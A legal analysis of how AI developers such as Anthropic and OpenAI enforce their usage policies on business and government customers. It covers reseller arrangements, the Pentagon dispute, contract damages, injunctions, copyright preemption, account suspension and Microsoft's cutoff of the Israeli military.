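Google has a public-sector agreement for sales through resellers. The customer signs an order form with the reseller, and the form incorporates Google's agreement, which gives Google a direct contract with the customer. Anthropic's agency terms work the same way when Carahsoft takes the order.

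Under this arrangement, Anthropic may cut off an agency if Carahsoft fails to pay for the agency's use, even if the agency has paid Carahsoft and followed every rule. Anthropic also has no duty to supply the agency directly once Anthropic's agreement with Carahsoft ends. An insurer buying through a reseller should ask for the right to pay the developer itself and keep the service on the same terms.

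### How Claude reached the Pentagon

The Pentagon obtained Claude largely through intermediaries, and its lawsuit with Anthropic has made part of the arrangement public. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Department of Defense (which the administration calls the Department of War) used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners.

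Those partners agreed to a special usage policy. As of January 2026, it had fewer restrictions than the commercial policy and allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court called the policy "a purely contractual limit", since Anthropic could not enforce it technically or directly see how the department used the models.

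The partners owed Anthropic compliance with the special policy because they had agreed to it. A partner that served as the department's prime contractor, the company holding the main contract, also owed the department whatever that contract promised. But the partners' agreement with Anthropic did not by itself bind the department. The department had a contractual duty to avoid mass surveillance only if it had accepted that restriction, either in the prime contract or in an agreement with Anthropic.

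A memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, is the best evidence of how the department saw its position. Michael complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned a use of Claude during active military operations. He wrote that the terms of service in Anthropic's existing contract with the department's prime contractor "clearly permitted" that use. His reliance on a contract between two private companies suggests that the department expected to stay within its terms, though it doesn't prove that the department had promised to do so.

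The complaint also shows how information passed through the intermediaries. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive had raised the question with a software vendor that supported the department's operations. The court found no sign in Michael's account that Anthropic had tried to stop the use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department that the company did not object to it.

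If the department had broken one of the two prohibitions, Anthropic's most straightforward contract claim would have been against the partner. The partner would have been liable if it had promised to ensure that its customer complied, but might not have been if it had promised only to pass on the policy. The partner could then have made its own claim against the department, but only if the prime contract contained the prohibition.

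Anthropic probably could not have bypassed the partner and sued the government under the prime contract. In *Erickson Air Crane v. United States* (1984), a federal appeals court held that the government generally consents to contract suits only by companies that contract with it directly. A more realistic option would have been commercial pressure. Anthropic could have told the partner that it would supply no new models, and the partner would have had to choose between its supplier and a very large customer.

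Anthropic also dealt with the government directly. In July 2025 the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Tillipman identifies this as an other transaction, a type of agreement outside the ordinary procurement rules, whose terms the two sides negotiate. If the agreement contained the two prohibitions, the department had a direct obligation to Anthropic to follow them in work done under the agreement. The court described the agreement's purpose and value, but not its rules on use.

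In autumn 2025, the department demanded a clause giving itself, its contractors and its subcontractors the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses" in a new deployment on its GenAI.mil platform. One direct agreement would then have given everyone involved in that deployment the same permission, with no narrower policy to pass down. The talks broke down in February 2026 over the two prohibitions.

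Several documents needed to settle who owed what are unpublished, including the full special policy and the prime contract. The court didn't name the partners in its account of the relationship, although Palantir, a data-analysis company with large defence contracts, announced in November 2024 that it would offer Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies on Amazon's cloud. It is unclear whether the special policy could change during a contract. The court described the policy's permissions as of January 2026 and described only the two prohibitions as constant, so earlier versions may have had different rules. It would depend on the wording of the contracts whether the partners had to accept each new version and whether any version bound the department.

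## What a developer can win in court for a breach

Suppose the November policy binds the insurer, and the insurer keeps refusing small claims without review. The developer could suspend the account without going to court, but it may prefer to keep the contract and sue. It can ask for damages, an order that the insurer stop refusing claims this way, or a declaration that the November policy applies. If the insurer has also infringed a copyright, the developer has further remedies, which is why much of the debate about usage policies is about copyright.

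### Damages when outsiders bear the loss

Damages for breach of contract compensate the injured party for its own loss. Section 3301 of California's Civil Code excludes any loss that is not "clearly ascertainable", so the developer would have to prove both that the breach cost it money and roughly how much.

The insurer refuses 10,000 small claims a month. Suppose a reviewer would have overturned 5 percent of those refusals, and the claims averaged $1,200. Policyholders lose $600,000 a month. The insurer keeps that money and saves another $150,000 by skipping the reviews. The developer still receives its $1 million monthly fee, and its only provable loss may be the staff time it spent investigating, say $200,000 in all.

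Many forbidden uses harm someone other than the developer. Unlawful surveillance harms the people under surveillance, and a disinformation campaign harms voters, while the developer gets paid for every query. Henderson and Lemley expect damages to be hard to establish even when a customer uses a model's output to build a rival product, because developers usually claim no ownership of the output. They cite a 2024 ruling that the social media company X could not show an injury from the copying of posts that belonged to its users.

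The developer's most plausible loss is to its reputation, if newspapers report that its model turned down valid claims. Its own contract may prevent it from recovering damages for that loss. ConductAtlas quotes a clause in Anthropic's commercial terms that excludes liability for consequential damages, including lost profits, business, revenue and goodwill. Developers write such clauses mainly to protect themselves from customers, but this one applies to "each party", so it also protects the customer if the developer sues.

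The developer also can't ordinarily claim what the insurer saved. From 12 November 2026 to the end of the contract, the insurer would avoid about $2 million in review costs, ten times the developer's provable loss. American courts occasionally make a party that deliberately broke a contract hand over its gains. In *Kansas v. Nebraska* (2015), the US Supreme Court ordered Nebraska to pay $1.8 million on top of Kansas's losses for taking too much water from a shared river. But that was a dispute between states over an agreement with the force of federal law, and courts seldom order such payments in disputes between companies. California also doesn't allow punitive damages for breach of contract alone.

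A liquidated damages clause sets the damages for a breach in advance. The developer might have asked for one that set $200,000 for every month the insurer sent out unreviewed refusals. California presumes that such a clause between businesses is valid, but its courts strike out a sum that bears no reasonable relationship to the harm the parties could have expected. A developer that expected almost no loss of its own would have trouble defending $200,000 a month, though it could point to the cost of audits and the difficulty of valuing lost trust.

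English law is more favourable to the developer on this point. In *ParkingEye v Beavis* (2015), the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge against a driver who overstayed a car park's two free hours by nearly an hour. The operator had lost nothing, but it had a legitimate interest in deterring people from overstaying, and the charge was not out of proportion to that interest. A developer has at least as good an interest in deterring misuse of its model. However, both developers' standard European terms are governed by Irish law, and Irish courts still apply the older test of whether the sum was a genuine estimate of the loss.

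### What a liability cap changes

Most commercial AI contracts also cap the total that one side can owe the other, usually at twelve months' fees. In an example from Honigman's *AI Insurance Gap*, a law firm's guide to technology contracts, a company that pays $100,000 a year could recover at most $100,000 from its supplier, even if its losses ran to hundreds of millions. The guide is about customers' claims against suppliers, but Anthropic's cap and one that ConductAtlas quotes from Cohere apply to both sides, so they also limit what the developer can recover.

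Suppose the insurer's contract caps each side's liability at the fees paid in the twelve months before a claim, and the insurer pays $1 million a month. If the developer claims on 1 January 2027, the cap is $12 million. The developer's provable loss is $200,000, so the cap would not reduce its damages.

The cap matters if policyholders sue the developer and it settles for, say, $30 million. Anthropic's standard terms require the customer to defend Anthropic against claims that arise from violations by the customer's users. If the insurer's contract has a similar promise and exempts it from the cap, the developer can try to recover the whole $30 million. If the promise falls under the cap, the developer recovers at most $12 million and bears the rest. Honigman reports that most agreements put the supplier's promises of this kind under the cap. A developer that worries about misuse should therefore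 negotiate an exemption for claims caused by breaches of the usage policy.

Small differences in wording can change the limit. Anthropic's clause counts fees "paid", while Cohere's counts fees "paid or payable". If the insurer stopped paying after December 2026 and the developer claimed on 1 July 2027, a cap based on fees paid would have fallen to $6 million, while one that included fees payable would still be $12 million. In either case, the developer could argue that the unpaid fees are a debt and so not subject to a cap on damages.

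A deliberate breach probably doesn't remove the cap on damages. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that companies can't limit their liability for wilfully injuring someone, but can limit it for a pure breach of contract. The insurer's lawyers could therefore tell its board, with some confidence, the most it could have to pay in damages for ignoring the November policy.

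### An order to stop

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. Anyone who disobeys one is in contempt of court and faces fines that don't depend on the developer's loss or the contract's cap on damages. An injunction is the most useful remedy for a developer that wants the practice to end, but judges don't grant one automatically.

The leading American case is about patents. MercExchange, which owned a patent on a method of selling goods online, won a jury verdict against eBay and asked for an injunction. The trial judge refused, partly because MercExchange had been willing to license its patents. The appeals court reversed, on the view that a patent owner who wins should nearly always get an injunction. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), the Supreme Court rejected both approaches and sent the case back. It held that a plaintiff seeking a permanent injunction must show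 four things:

- It has suffered an irreparable injury.
- Money and other ordinary legal remedies can't adequately compensate for that injury.
- The balance of hardships between the two sides justifies an order.
- An order would not harm the public interest.

Federal courts have since applied this test well beyond patents. The developer would have a strong argument on the public interest, because policyholders benefit from having someone read their claims. It would also have a reasonably good argument on hardship, since the reviews would cost the insurer $150,000 a month and the insurer had agreed to follow the policy.

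Irreparable injury is harder to prove because the developer must show injury to itself. It would need something like emails from other customers who had left or were threatening to leave over the insurer's conduct, or a letter from a regulator holding the developer partly responsible. General evidence that automated refusals are dangerous would not be enough. Register.com got its injunction against Verio because Verio's sales calls were damaging Register.com's relations with its customers and partners, and the trial judge found that nobody could estimate the resulting loss with any precision.

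Contracts often state that a breach will cause irreparable harm. Judges give such a clause some weight, but most still want evidence. They also consider delay, so a developer that learned of the unreviewed refusals in December and asked for an urgent order in June would have to explain why it could tolerate the harm for six months. The insurer would also ask why the developer needed a court order when it could switch off the service itself.

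The rule also has to be clear enough to enforce. Under section 3390 of the Civil Code, California courts won't order someone to perform an agreement if its terms don't make clear what that person must do. A judge could order the insurer to have a licensed adjuster open each file before a refusal goes out. An order to "meaningfully review" each recommendation, in the words of Anthropic's policy, would lead to repeated disputes over how long adjusters had spent on each file. Policyholders who sued the health insurer Cigna in 2023 alleged that its doctors had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each refusal.

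English courts are more willing to order a party to keep a promise if it was a promise not to do something. Since *Doherty v Allman* (1878), they have normally enforced such promises without first weighing the damage. In England, a developer would therefore do better with the rule "do not issue a refusal that no qualified person has reviewed" than with "review every refusal". In Germany, a party to a contract is generally entitled to performance and not just compensation, and a court can fine a company up to €250,000 for each violation of an order to stop.

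If the dispute is about which policy applies, the developer can ask for a declaration. A declaration states the parties' rights without ordering anything, so the developer doesn't have to prove irreparable harm. The insurer could also ask for one, and might prefer to do so before the developer cuts off its access. A large regulated company would rarely ignore a declaration that it was in breach, since a judge who later heard the dispute would have little patience with it.

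### Promises, conditions and copyright

Copyright law would give the developer more than contract law does. A copyright owner can recover the infringer's profits as well as its own losses. If it registered the work in time, it can instead ask for statutory damages of up to $150,000 for each work that the defendant wilfully infringed. It can also sue people it has no contract with.

A copyright licence is permission to do things that would otherwise infringe, such as copying a program. It may contain both promises and conditions. If a licensee breaks a promise, the permission continues and the owner can sue only for breach of contract. If the licensee fails to meet a condition, the permission doesn't cover its copying, so the copying infringes copyright.

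*Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) concerned open-source software for model railways. Robert Jacobsen's project let anyone download and change its files for free, "provided that" they credited the original authors and described their changes. Matthew Katzer's company used some of the files in a commercial product without doing so. The trial court treated this as only a breach of contract, but the Federal Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed. It held that "provided that" creates a condition under California law. It also held that without such conditions, an author who gives software away might have no effective remedy, because there is no price from which to calculate damages.

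When the case went back to the trial court, however, the judge refused the injunction because Jacobsen had not shown any specific harm. The two sides settled in 2010, and Katzer agreed to pay $100,000.

Developers' current contracts mix the language of promises and conditions. In an agreement for government customers, OpenAI lists things the "Customer will not" do, including violating its usage policies, which is the language of a promise. Anthropic permits its government customers to use its services "subject to these Terms", which is closer to a condition. But the Ninth Circuit's decision in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) suggests that a developer would gain very little by rewriting every rule as a condition.

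Blizzard makes the online game *World of Warcraft*. MDY sold Glider, a program that automatically played the early levels for players. Blizzard's terms forbade such programs. Blizzard argued that players who used Glider exceeded their licence and so infringed its copyright each time their computers loaded the game into memory, and that MDY was responsible for helping them.

The Ninth Circuit held that the ban on such programs was only a promise. It added a more general requirement that a breach infringes copyright only if it is connected to one of the rights that copyright gives an owner, such as the right to copy or adapt the work. Playing with Glider did neither. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, a software company could turn any conduct it disliked into infringement by making its licence depend on it. (MDY still lost on a separate claim, under a statute against tools that get around technical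 protections.)

Most rules in a usage policy fail this test. Refusing a claim without reading the file, tracking someone without consent and aiming a weapon have nothing to do with copying or adapting the model. In the Ninth Circuit, a developer could therefore hardly use copyright to enforce such rules, even if it clearly owned the copyright in its model and had written every rule as a condition.

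The insurer only sends files to the developer's computers and receives recommendations. It never copies the model, so it doesn't need a copyright licence to use it.

### The case that the restrictions are a mirage

Henderson and Lemley argue that developers may have no copyright to license, starting with outputs. In 2023 the US Copyright Office compared a person who writes a prompt to someone giving instructions to a commissioned artist, and declined to register material whose expression came from the machine. If anyone can claim authorship, it is more likely to be the user than the developer. Anthropic's consumer terms transfer whatever rights it has in outputs to users who comply with its terms, but if it has no rights to transfer, users would lose nothing if a breach undid the transfer.

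Henderson and Lemley give two reasons why copyright may not protect model weights. First, engineers choose the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the billions of individual numbers, so the weights may lack a human author. Second, the numbers work as a procedure for turning inputs into outputs, and copyright doesn't protect procedures. Courts do protect the ones and zeros of an ordinary program, which nobody reads either, but Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler translates those from code that a person wrote, while nobody writes weights in any form.

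A developer could instead claim that its weights contain a protected collection of training data. But it rarely owns that data, and it would be making the same argument as the authors and publishers who are suing it. The software that runs a model probably qualifies for copyright, but a user can replace it with another program.

When Henderson and Lemley wrote, no court had decided whether copyright protects model weights, and their conclusion is less certain for weights than for outputs. A judge might see more human authorship than they do in the months of choices behind a model. But a developer that sued would have to spend years litigating that question before the court considered the customer's conduct.

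Contract law is the natural alternative, but Henderson and Lemley raise the problem of preemption. Federal copyright law overrides state law that creates equivalent rights, and contract law is state law. Preemption can apply even to material that copyright doesn't protect, because Congress left some things unprotected so that everyone could use them. Copyright law could therefore block a developer's contract claim even if the developer has no copyright to enforce.

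Federal appeals courts disagree about when copyright law blocks a contract claim. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a licence that came in the box with a database of telephone listings and barred commercial use. It reasoned that a contract binds only the people who agree to it, whereas a copyright binds everyone. Many courts follow that view, but the Second Circuit doesn't. Genius, a website that publishes song lyrics transcribed by its users, accused Google of displaying copied transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and in 2022 the Second Circuit rejected its contract claim as, in substance, an attempt to control copying.

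William Alsup, a federal judge in California, went further in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024). Bright Data collected public posts from X and sold them, against X's terms. Alsup held that X could not use state law to create a private copyright system over posts its users owned, because this would conflict with the balance Congress had struck between copyright owners and the public. His ruling doesn't bind other judges, but Henderson and Lemley think it could be decisive for AI terms if other courts follow it.

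Preemption threatens some terms much more than others. Henderson and Lemley consider bans on using outputs to train competing models the most vulnerable, because they directly restrict copying and adaptation and also suppress competition. Rules against harmful uses are more likely to survive, because they govern what someone does with an output and serve purposes outside copyright, such as privacy and public safety. Henderson and Lemley expect "highly specific terms furthest from copying" to do best. A rule that a qualified adjuster must review each refusal fits that description well.

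Other legal theories offer the developer little. The Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that someone with lawful access to a computer doesn't violate the federal anti-hacking statute just by using it for a forbidden purpose, and the insurer pays for its access. In California, the tort of interfering with another's property requires some harm to the property itself, such as an overloaded server, and the insurer's use doesn't cause any.

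### Licences for models that anyone can download

Henderson and Lemley's criticism applies most strongly to open-weight models, which developers publish for others to download and run. Once someone has downloaded a model, the developer has no account to close, so it has to rely on a court. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 developers, 12 of which released the weights of their main models.

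Someone who downloads a model may never have accepted its licence. Meta and Stability AI, which makes the Stable Diffusion image models, ask people who download from their official pages to accept a licence. But other people upload copies elsewhere, sometimes after changing or removing the licence. Henderson and Lemley found a version of Stable Diffusion that anyone could use through a page with no terms.

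An open-source licence is supposed to be enforceable through copyright, as in *Jacobsen*. The owner doesn't need to prove that a user agreed to anything, because without the licence the user has no right to copy the work. If copyright doesn't protect a model's weights, the developer loses that claim. Klyman noted that more than 3,000 models on the sharing platform Hugging Face used Meta's Llama 2 licence, so a single ruling on whether copyright covers weights could affect many users.

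When Meta's first Llama model spread online in 2023, the company sent copyright takedown notices to websites that hosted unofficial copies. According to Henderson and Lemley, it gave up as the copies multiplied and recipients began to contest the notices.

Unlike an anonymous user, a large company that downloads a model from the official page has clicked to accept a licence, so the developer can sue it for breach of contract. But the company doesn't depend on the developer after the download, so if it defies a revised policy, it risks at most a lawsuit over losses that the developer can hardly prove.

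### Why developers had not sued

Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued over its use restrictions when they wrote in December 2024, and the 2025 journal version of their article reports no such suit either. Developers had good opportunities to sue when people used open image models to make sexual images of others without consent, in plain breach of the licences, but it was San Francisco's city attorney who sued the websites involved.

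In December 2024, Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models, sued a group that had allegedly used stolen customer credentials to access the models and produce harmful images. It obtained an order to seize a website. But it relied mainly on statutes against hacking, circumvention and racketeering, and the defendants were intruders rather than customers. Anthropic's 2026 suit against the Pentagon is about the government's reaction to two of Anthropic's restrictions, not a breach of them. Disputes with large customers may also never become public, because many commercial contracts require private arbitration.

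Henderson and Lemley attribute the reluctance partly to the developers' own interests. Developers train their models on material from websites whose terms often forbid it, so a developer that persuaded a court to enforce its usage policy strictly would strengthen those websites' case against it. If it lost on preemption, its terms would become harder to enforce against every customer. The cost of a suit matters less to companies of this size, though even they would hesitate to spend $2 million on lawyers to recover $200,000.

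Still, companies often comply with terms they could defeat in court, because litigation is slow and expensive even for the winner. Henderson and Lemley partly accept this point, and report having seen developers threaten to enforce their terms. The threat would particularly worry an insurer, because in a lawsuit it would have to hand over internal records of how many claim refusals nobody had read, and policyholders' lawyers would want those records.

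How much legal risk deters a breach depends on the company. A cautious legal department may follow the policy without calculating what a breach would cost. A powerful deployer is more likely to do the calculation. The insurer, for example, would save $2 million by ignoring the policy and would likely owe $200,000 in damages, so it would come out ahead. Legal risk changes that result only if the insurer expects an injunction, embarrassing disclosures or the loss of the model.

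### What the criticism leaves standing

Much of Henderson and Lemley's argument doesn't apply to the insurer's contract. The insurer's officers signed an agreement that names the usage policy, so the developer doesn't have to prove that a web page gave enough notice. The model stays on the developer's computers, so the developer can control access whether or not it owns a copyright in the weights. The contract also binds the company whose conduct the developer wants to change.

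Preemption is also a smaller risk. The insurer promised to pay, which Henderson and Lemley say makes preemption less likely in most courts. The review requirement also doesn't restrict copying. Alsup distinguished X's mass-market terms from "an arm's length contract between two sophisticated parties". But in *Universal Instruments v. Micro Systems Engineering* (2019), the Second Circuit held that copyright law preempted a claim between two companies over the reuse of software code, so a ban on training rival models could still fail in New York, even in a negotiated agreement.

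Henderson and Lemley are right that the developer can probably prove the insurer's breach but would struggle to show what the breach cost it. They would prefer legislatures to prohibit harmful uses directly. A statute requiring human review of insurance refusals could provide for fines and let policyholders claim their own losses. A contract between the insurer and its software supplier can't easily do either.

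### Losing a right by not using it

A developer that knows about a breach and does nothing may lose its right to complain. In California, a waiver is the intentional surrender of a known right, either expressly or by conduct so inconsistent with enforcing the right that the other side reasonably believes the developer has given it up. The side claiming a waiver must prove it by clear and convincing evidence.

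Suppose the developer's support engineers help the insurer speed up its refusal software in January 2027 and notice that no one reviews the results. The developer sends an invoice every month and doesn't object until September, when it sues after a newspaper reports on the practice. The insurer will argue that eight months of help and invoices amounted to permission. That argument would be much weaker if the engineers had seen only the software's speed, because nobody can waive a right to object to something they don't know about.

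Most commercial contracts contain a no-waiver clause, which typically provides that a party does not give up a term by delaying its enforcement and that any waiver must be in writing. Such a clause would help the developer, particularly if it had merely been slow to act. But American courts, including California's, have held that a party can also waive the no-waiver clause by behaving as though neither that clause nor the unenforced term mattered.

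English courts generally enforce clauses stating that delay is not a waiver, but with limits. In *Tele2 v Post Office* (2009), the Post Office could end a contract for selling phone cards because Tele2 had missed a deadline for providing guarantees. It continued with the contract for almost a year before trying to end it. The Court of Appeal held that, despite a clause of this kind, the Post Office had chosen to keep the contract going and could no longer end it over the missed deadline. A developer under English law that keeps supplying an insurer it knows to be in breach also risks losing its right to terminate, although it could still claim damages.

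The developer can usually withdraw a waiver for the future by giving reasonable notice, unless the insurer has relied on it in a way that would make withdrawal unfair. If the insurer had let its last adjusters go in March because the developer seemed content, a court might give it several months to hire replacements. The developer would do better to write as soon as it learns of the breach, stating that it objects, that it is continuing the service for now, and that it reserves its rights. The letter takes little effort, and it would also answer the charge of delay if the developer later asked for an injunction.

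## Finding a breach and cutting off access

Developers mostly enforce their usage policies by restricting the customer's account, without going to court. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can stop the service within minutes, without having to prove a loss or an irreparable injury. A customer that thinks it has done nothing wrong then has to bring the case itself. Anthropic's standard terms require both sides to try to settle a dispute informally for 45 days before either can start arbitration, although a customer can ask a judge for an urgent order sooner. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement set the period at 60 days. The insurer decides thousands of claims a week and could hardly wait that long.

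All this assumes the developer knows about the breach. How much it can find out depends on what its contract lets it look at and on whose computers the model runs.

### From a log to a closed account

Enforcement on a hosted model usually starts with logging what a customer sends and what the model returns. The insurer's logs would contain claims files with medical reports and bank details, so the developer needs the customer's permission to search them for breaches. OpenAI's agreement expressly let it use customer content to enforce its policies and prevent abuse. Anthropic's terms treat the content as the customer's confidential information, which Anthropic may use to exercise its rights under the contract. That probably covers compliance checks, since Anthropic says in its usage policy that it monitors use, but a customer that negotiated a stricter confidentiality clause could dispute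 this.

Nobody could read all of these records, so developers run classifiers, programs that estimate how likely a text is to break a rule. Some only flag a request for later review, while others block it immediately. Classifiers make mistakes, and they make more of them when a customer sends more requests. If the insurer sends 200,000 requests a month and a classifier wrongly flags one in a thousand, the developer gets 200 false alarms from this customer. Anthropic acknowledges in its current policy that a block does not by itself indicate a violation. It also lets some security and life-science users apply for adjusted safeguards.

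Safeguards can obstruct a legitimate customer even when nobody suspects a breach. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had worked promptly with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and saw no sign that the agency was dissatisfied.

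The developer's staff may then read the flagged material. Anthropic's terms limit access to employees, agents and advisers who need the information and have a duty to keep it confidential. A reviewer who leaked a claims file would put the developer in breach. Under OpenAI's agreement, a breach of confidentiality was one of the few breaches for which either side could claim indirect losses such as lost profits.

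The insurer's requests look the same whether or not an adjuster reads the model's answer, so even a careful reviewer would see nothing wrong with them. The logs would be more useful if the insurer also had the model send the letters. If the logs showed thousands of refusal letters a month, each sent two seconds after the model recommended refusing, the developer would have good evidence that no one had reviewed the refusals.

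The developer can also ask the insurer for information about its compliance. Anthropic's customers must cooperate with reasonable requests for such information, including requests to verify how they use the service. A developer with this clause could ask who reviews the insurer's refusals and what qualifications they have, and could request the review records for fifty recent cases. The clause doesn't let the developer inspect the insurer's office. But if the insurer refused to answer a reasonable request, that would itself be a breach, which the developer could prove from its own correspondence. A false answer would be worse for the insurer because it could lead to a fraud claim.

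Once the developer has evidence, the mildest step is a warning. ConductAtlas records that Anthropic added warnings to its enforcement measures in the policy that took effect in November 2026. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises a warning before suspending a customer. OpenAI's agreement required reasonable efforts to give notice beforehand, but allowed suspension without notice where reasonably necessary. Anthropic promises reasonable efforts to give written notice of a suspension, but does not commit to giving it in advance. A developer still has reasons to write to a large customer first, because the letter can start the period for curing the breach and helps show that the developer has not waived its rights.

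A developer can also throttle an account, or limit how many requests it may send. Both companies' contracts allow them to restrict part of the service. Suppose the insurer brings back enough adjusters to provide 500 hours of review a month. At fifteen minutes each, they could review 2,000 refusals, and the developer might limit the account to match. The limit would be crude because it would apply to all requests, since the developer can't know in advance which claims the model will recommend refusing. Some people with valid claims would wait longer for their money.

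A developer can suspend service while a dispute continues, but the wording of the main agreement determines how sure it has to be of a breach. Anthropic's agreement lets it suspend a customer if it "reasonably believes or determines" that the customer is breaking the rules. Anthropic's November usage policy requires only suspicion, but a customer would argue that the agreement's higher standard applies. OpenAI's 2025 agreement was stricter because, outside emergencies and legal requirements, it allowed suspension only if the customer "violates" the agreement or the policies, so an honest mistake by OpenAI was no defence. OpenAI now reserves the right in its usage policies to withhold access when it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect someone, but a customer still on the 2025 agreement could argue that the agreement overrides the policies.

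Termination for breach takes longer, since both contracts give the customer 30 days after notice to fix the breach. It can also cost the customer far more than a lawsuit. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, if OpenAI terminated for the customer's breach, any unpaid part of the customer's minimum commitment became due immediately, and the liability cap did not apply to it.

If the insurer had agreed to such a clause and lost its contract on 31 December 2026, it would owe $12 million and have no model. The $12 million is sixty times the damages the developer might prove ($200,000) and six times what the insurer would save by ignoring the policy. The insurer would argue that the clause is a penalty, because the developer would collect a year's fees without supplying anything. A California court might well agree, but the insurer's board could not count on it.

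### When the developer gets it wrong

A developer that suspends a customer without the right to do so is in breach of contract. Standard terms limit its liability for that mistake, and Anthropic's exclude all liability for the consequences of a suspension. The insurer could argue that this exclusion covers only suspensions on the grounds the contract lists, and so doesn't protect a developer that had no reasonable belief in a breach.

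Even if that argument succeeded, the same terms would still limit damages and exclude the cost of a substitute service. After a wrongful two-week suspension, the insurer might recover little more than the roughly $500,000 it had paid for those weeks.

Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, a customer that broke the restrictions on use could be liable for indirect losses, including, in principle, profits from business that OpenAI lost as a result. Anthropic's terms exclude such a claim. OpenAI was liable for a customer's indirect losses from a wrongful suspension only if it had acted with gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

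The insurer's better option would be to seek an urgent order restoring its access. It could show irreparable injury much more easily than the developer could, by pointing to thousands of policyholders waiting for payment and to regulators' deadlines for deciding claims. A judge would also notice that an abrupt suspension hurts many of the people the review requirement is supposed to protect. The developer would do better to give the insurer a few weeks to change its process, unless the misuse is causing serious harm.

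The developer may also lose the customer after a mistaken suspension, and other large companies will hear about it. They are unlikely to build an essential process on a service that might stop because of a classifier's error. This gives the developer a reason to be cautious about suspending its largest accounts, even when it has probably found a real breach.

### What the developer can see

The developer can see most about how its model is used when customers reach it through the ordinary hosted service. The developer receives every request and can usually tell which account sent it and how fast requests arrive. It can often recognise the software that sent them. In January 2026, for example, Anthropic began blocking outside tools that posed as its own coding program, Claude Code. But if the insurer buys claims software from a vendor, the developer may see only the vendor's account, with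 requests from dozens of insurers mixed together.

Some customers negotiate zero retention, under which the developer processes each request and then deletes the text. A classifier can still examine the text as it passes through, and the contract may let the developer keep the resulting score. But nobody can later check whether the classifier was right, and the developer can't search old requests when it discovers a new kind of misuse or a newspaper reports one. Insurers, hospitals and banks have the best reasons to ask for zero retention because they hold the most sensitive data, and their decisions also fall under the rules on high-risk uses most often.

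When a customer uses a model through another company's cloud, the developer may have a direct contract with the customer but only an indirect view of what the customer does. Anthropic was in this situation on Amazon's Bedrock under the 2024 terms. The terms Anthropic (2024) wrote for Google's cloud likewise put the customer under contract with Anthropic.

The cloud provider sees more, but may have little interest in enforcing someone else's rules. In 2024, Klyman compared the policies of Anthropic and the six other developers whose models Amazon offered, across 127 categories of forbidden use. Anthropic's policy matched each of the others on fewer than 60 percent of the categories. Amazon would have needed several sets of filters to enforce all seven policies, and Klyman saw little evidence that cloud providers had built any.

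A developer can see even less on a government's isolated network, as the California court's order of August 2026 showed. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version the Pentagon used, had much weaker monitoring, which recorded a risk score for each prompt but could not block a request or change the model's behaviour. Anthropic could not see the scores.

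This is why the court called the Pentagon's usage policy purely contractual. The government's case against Anthropic had originally relied on the claim that the company kept backdoor access to its models on national security systems, but the government had backed away from this by the time of the ruling.

Training might still lead the model to refuse some forbidden requests on such a network, but Anthropic would learn of the requests only from the department, its partners or a leak. Because the risk scores existed, a contract could have required someone with a security clearance, such as an inspector general, to check them and report serious breaches. OpenAI instead negotiated its own technical safeguards into its Pentagon agreement.

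Once a company has downloaded a model's weights, the developer normally can't see how the model is used. The developer can still refuse support or future models, which may matter if the company wants the next version.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

The best-documented case of a technology company cutting off a powerful customer concerns cloud storage as much as AI. In May 2025, Microsoft published the results of a review of the Israeli military's use of its Azure cloud and AI services, which had worried employees and the public (Microsoft, 2025). The company and an outside firm interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents, and found no evidence that anyone had used the technology to target or harm people in Gaza.

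On 6 August *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls it had collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's standard terms forbid this, and its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation Follow Up* confirms that the standard acceptable use policy bound the Israeli defence ministry. Microsoft announced a new review on 15 August. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services.

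Microsoft's investigators reached this conclusion without opening any of the military's files, because the company promises customers not to read their content in this kind of investigation. They used Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. These records supported parts of the newspaper's report, showing that the ministry had used Microsoft's AI services and its storage in the Netherlands. Smith thanked *The Guardian* and acknowledged that its sources had information Microsoft could not access.

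A developer can find evidence of a breach in its business records even if it can't read a customer's data. Invoices show which services the customer buys and how much it uses them, and emails with the customer's engineers may show why. But Microsoft had most of these records all along and did not act after its earlier review, which focused on targeting and harm. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* attributes the company's later action to outside journalism and the legal review that followed, rather than to criticism from its own staff.

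Fifty days passed between the first article and the announcement, but the unit appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the article, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's summary of later reporting by *The Guardian*. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. According to SecurityWeek, Microsoft would not say how it would stop the work from moving to another of the hundreds of Azure subscriptions the military holds. Microsoft cut off services that broke its terms, but there is little reason to think the surveillance stopped.

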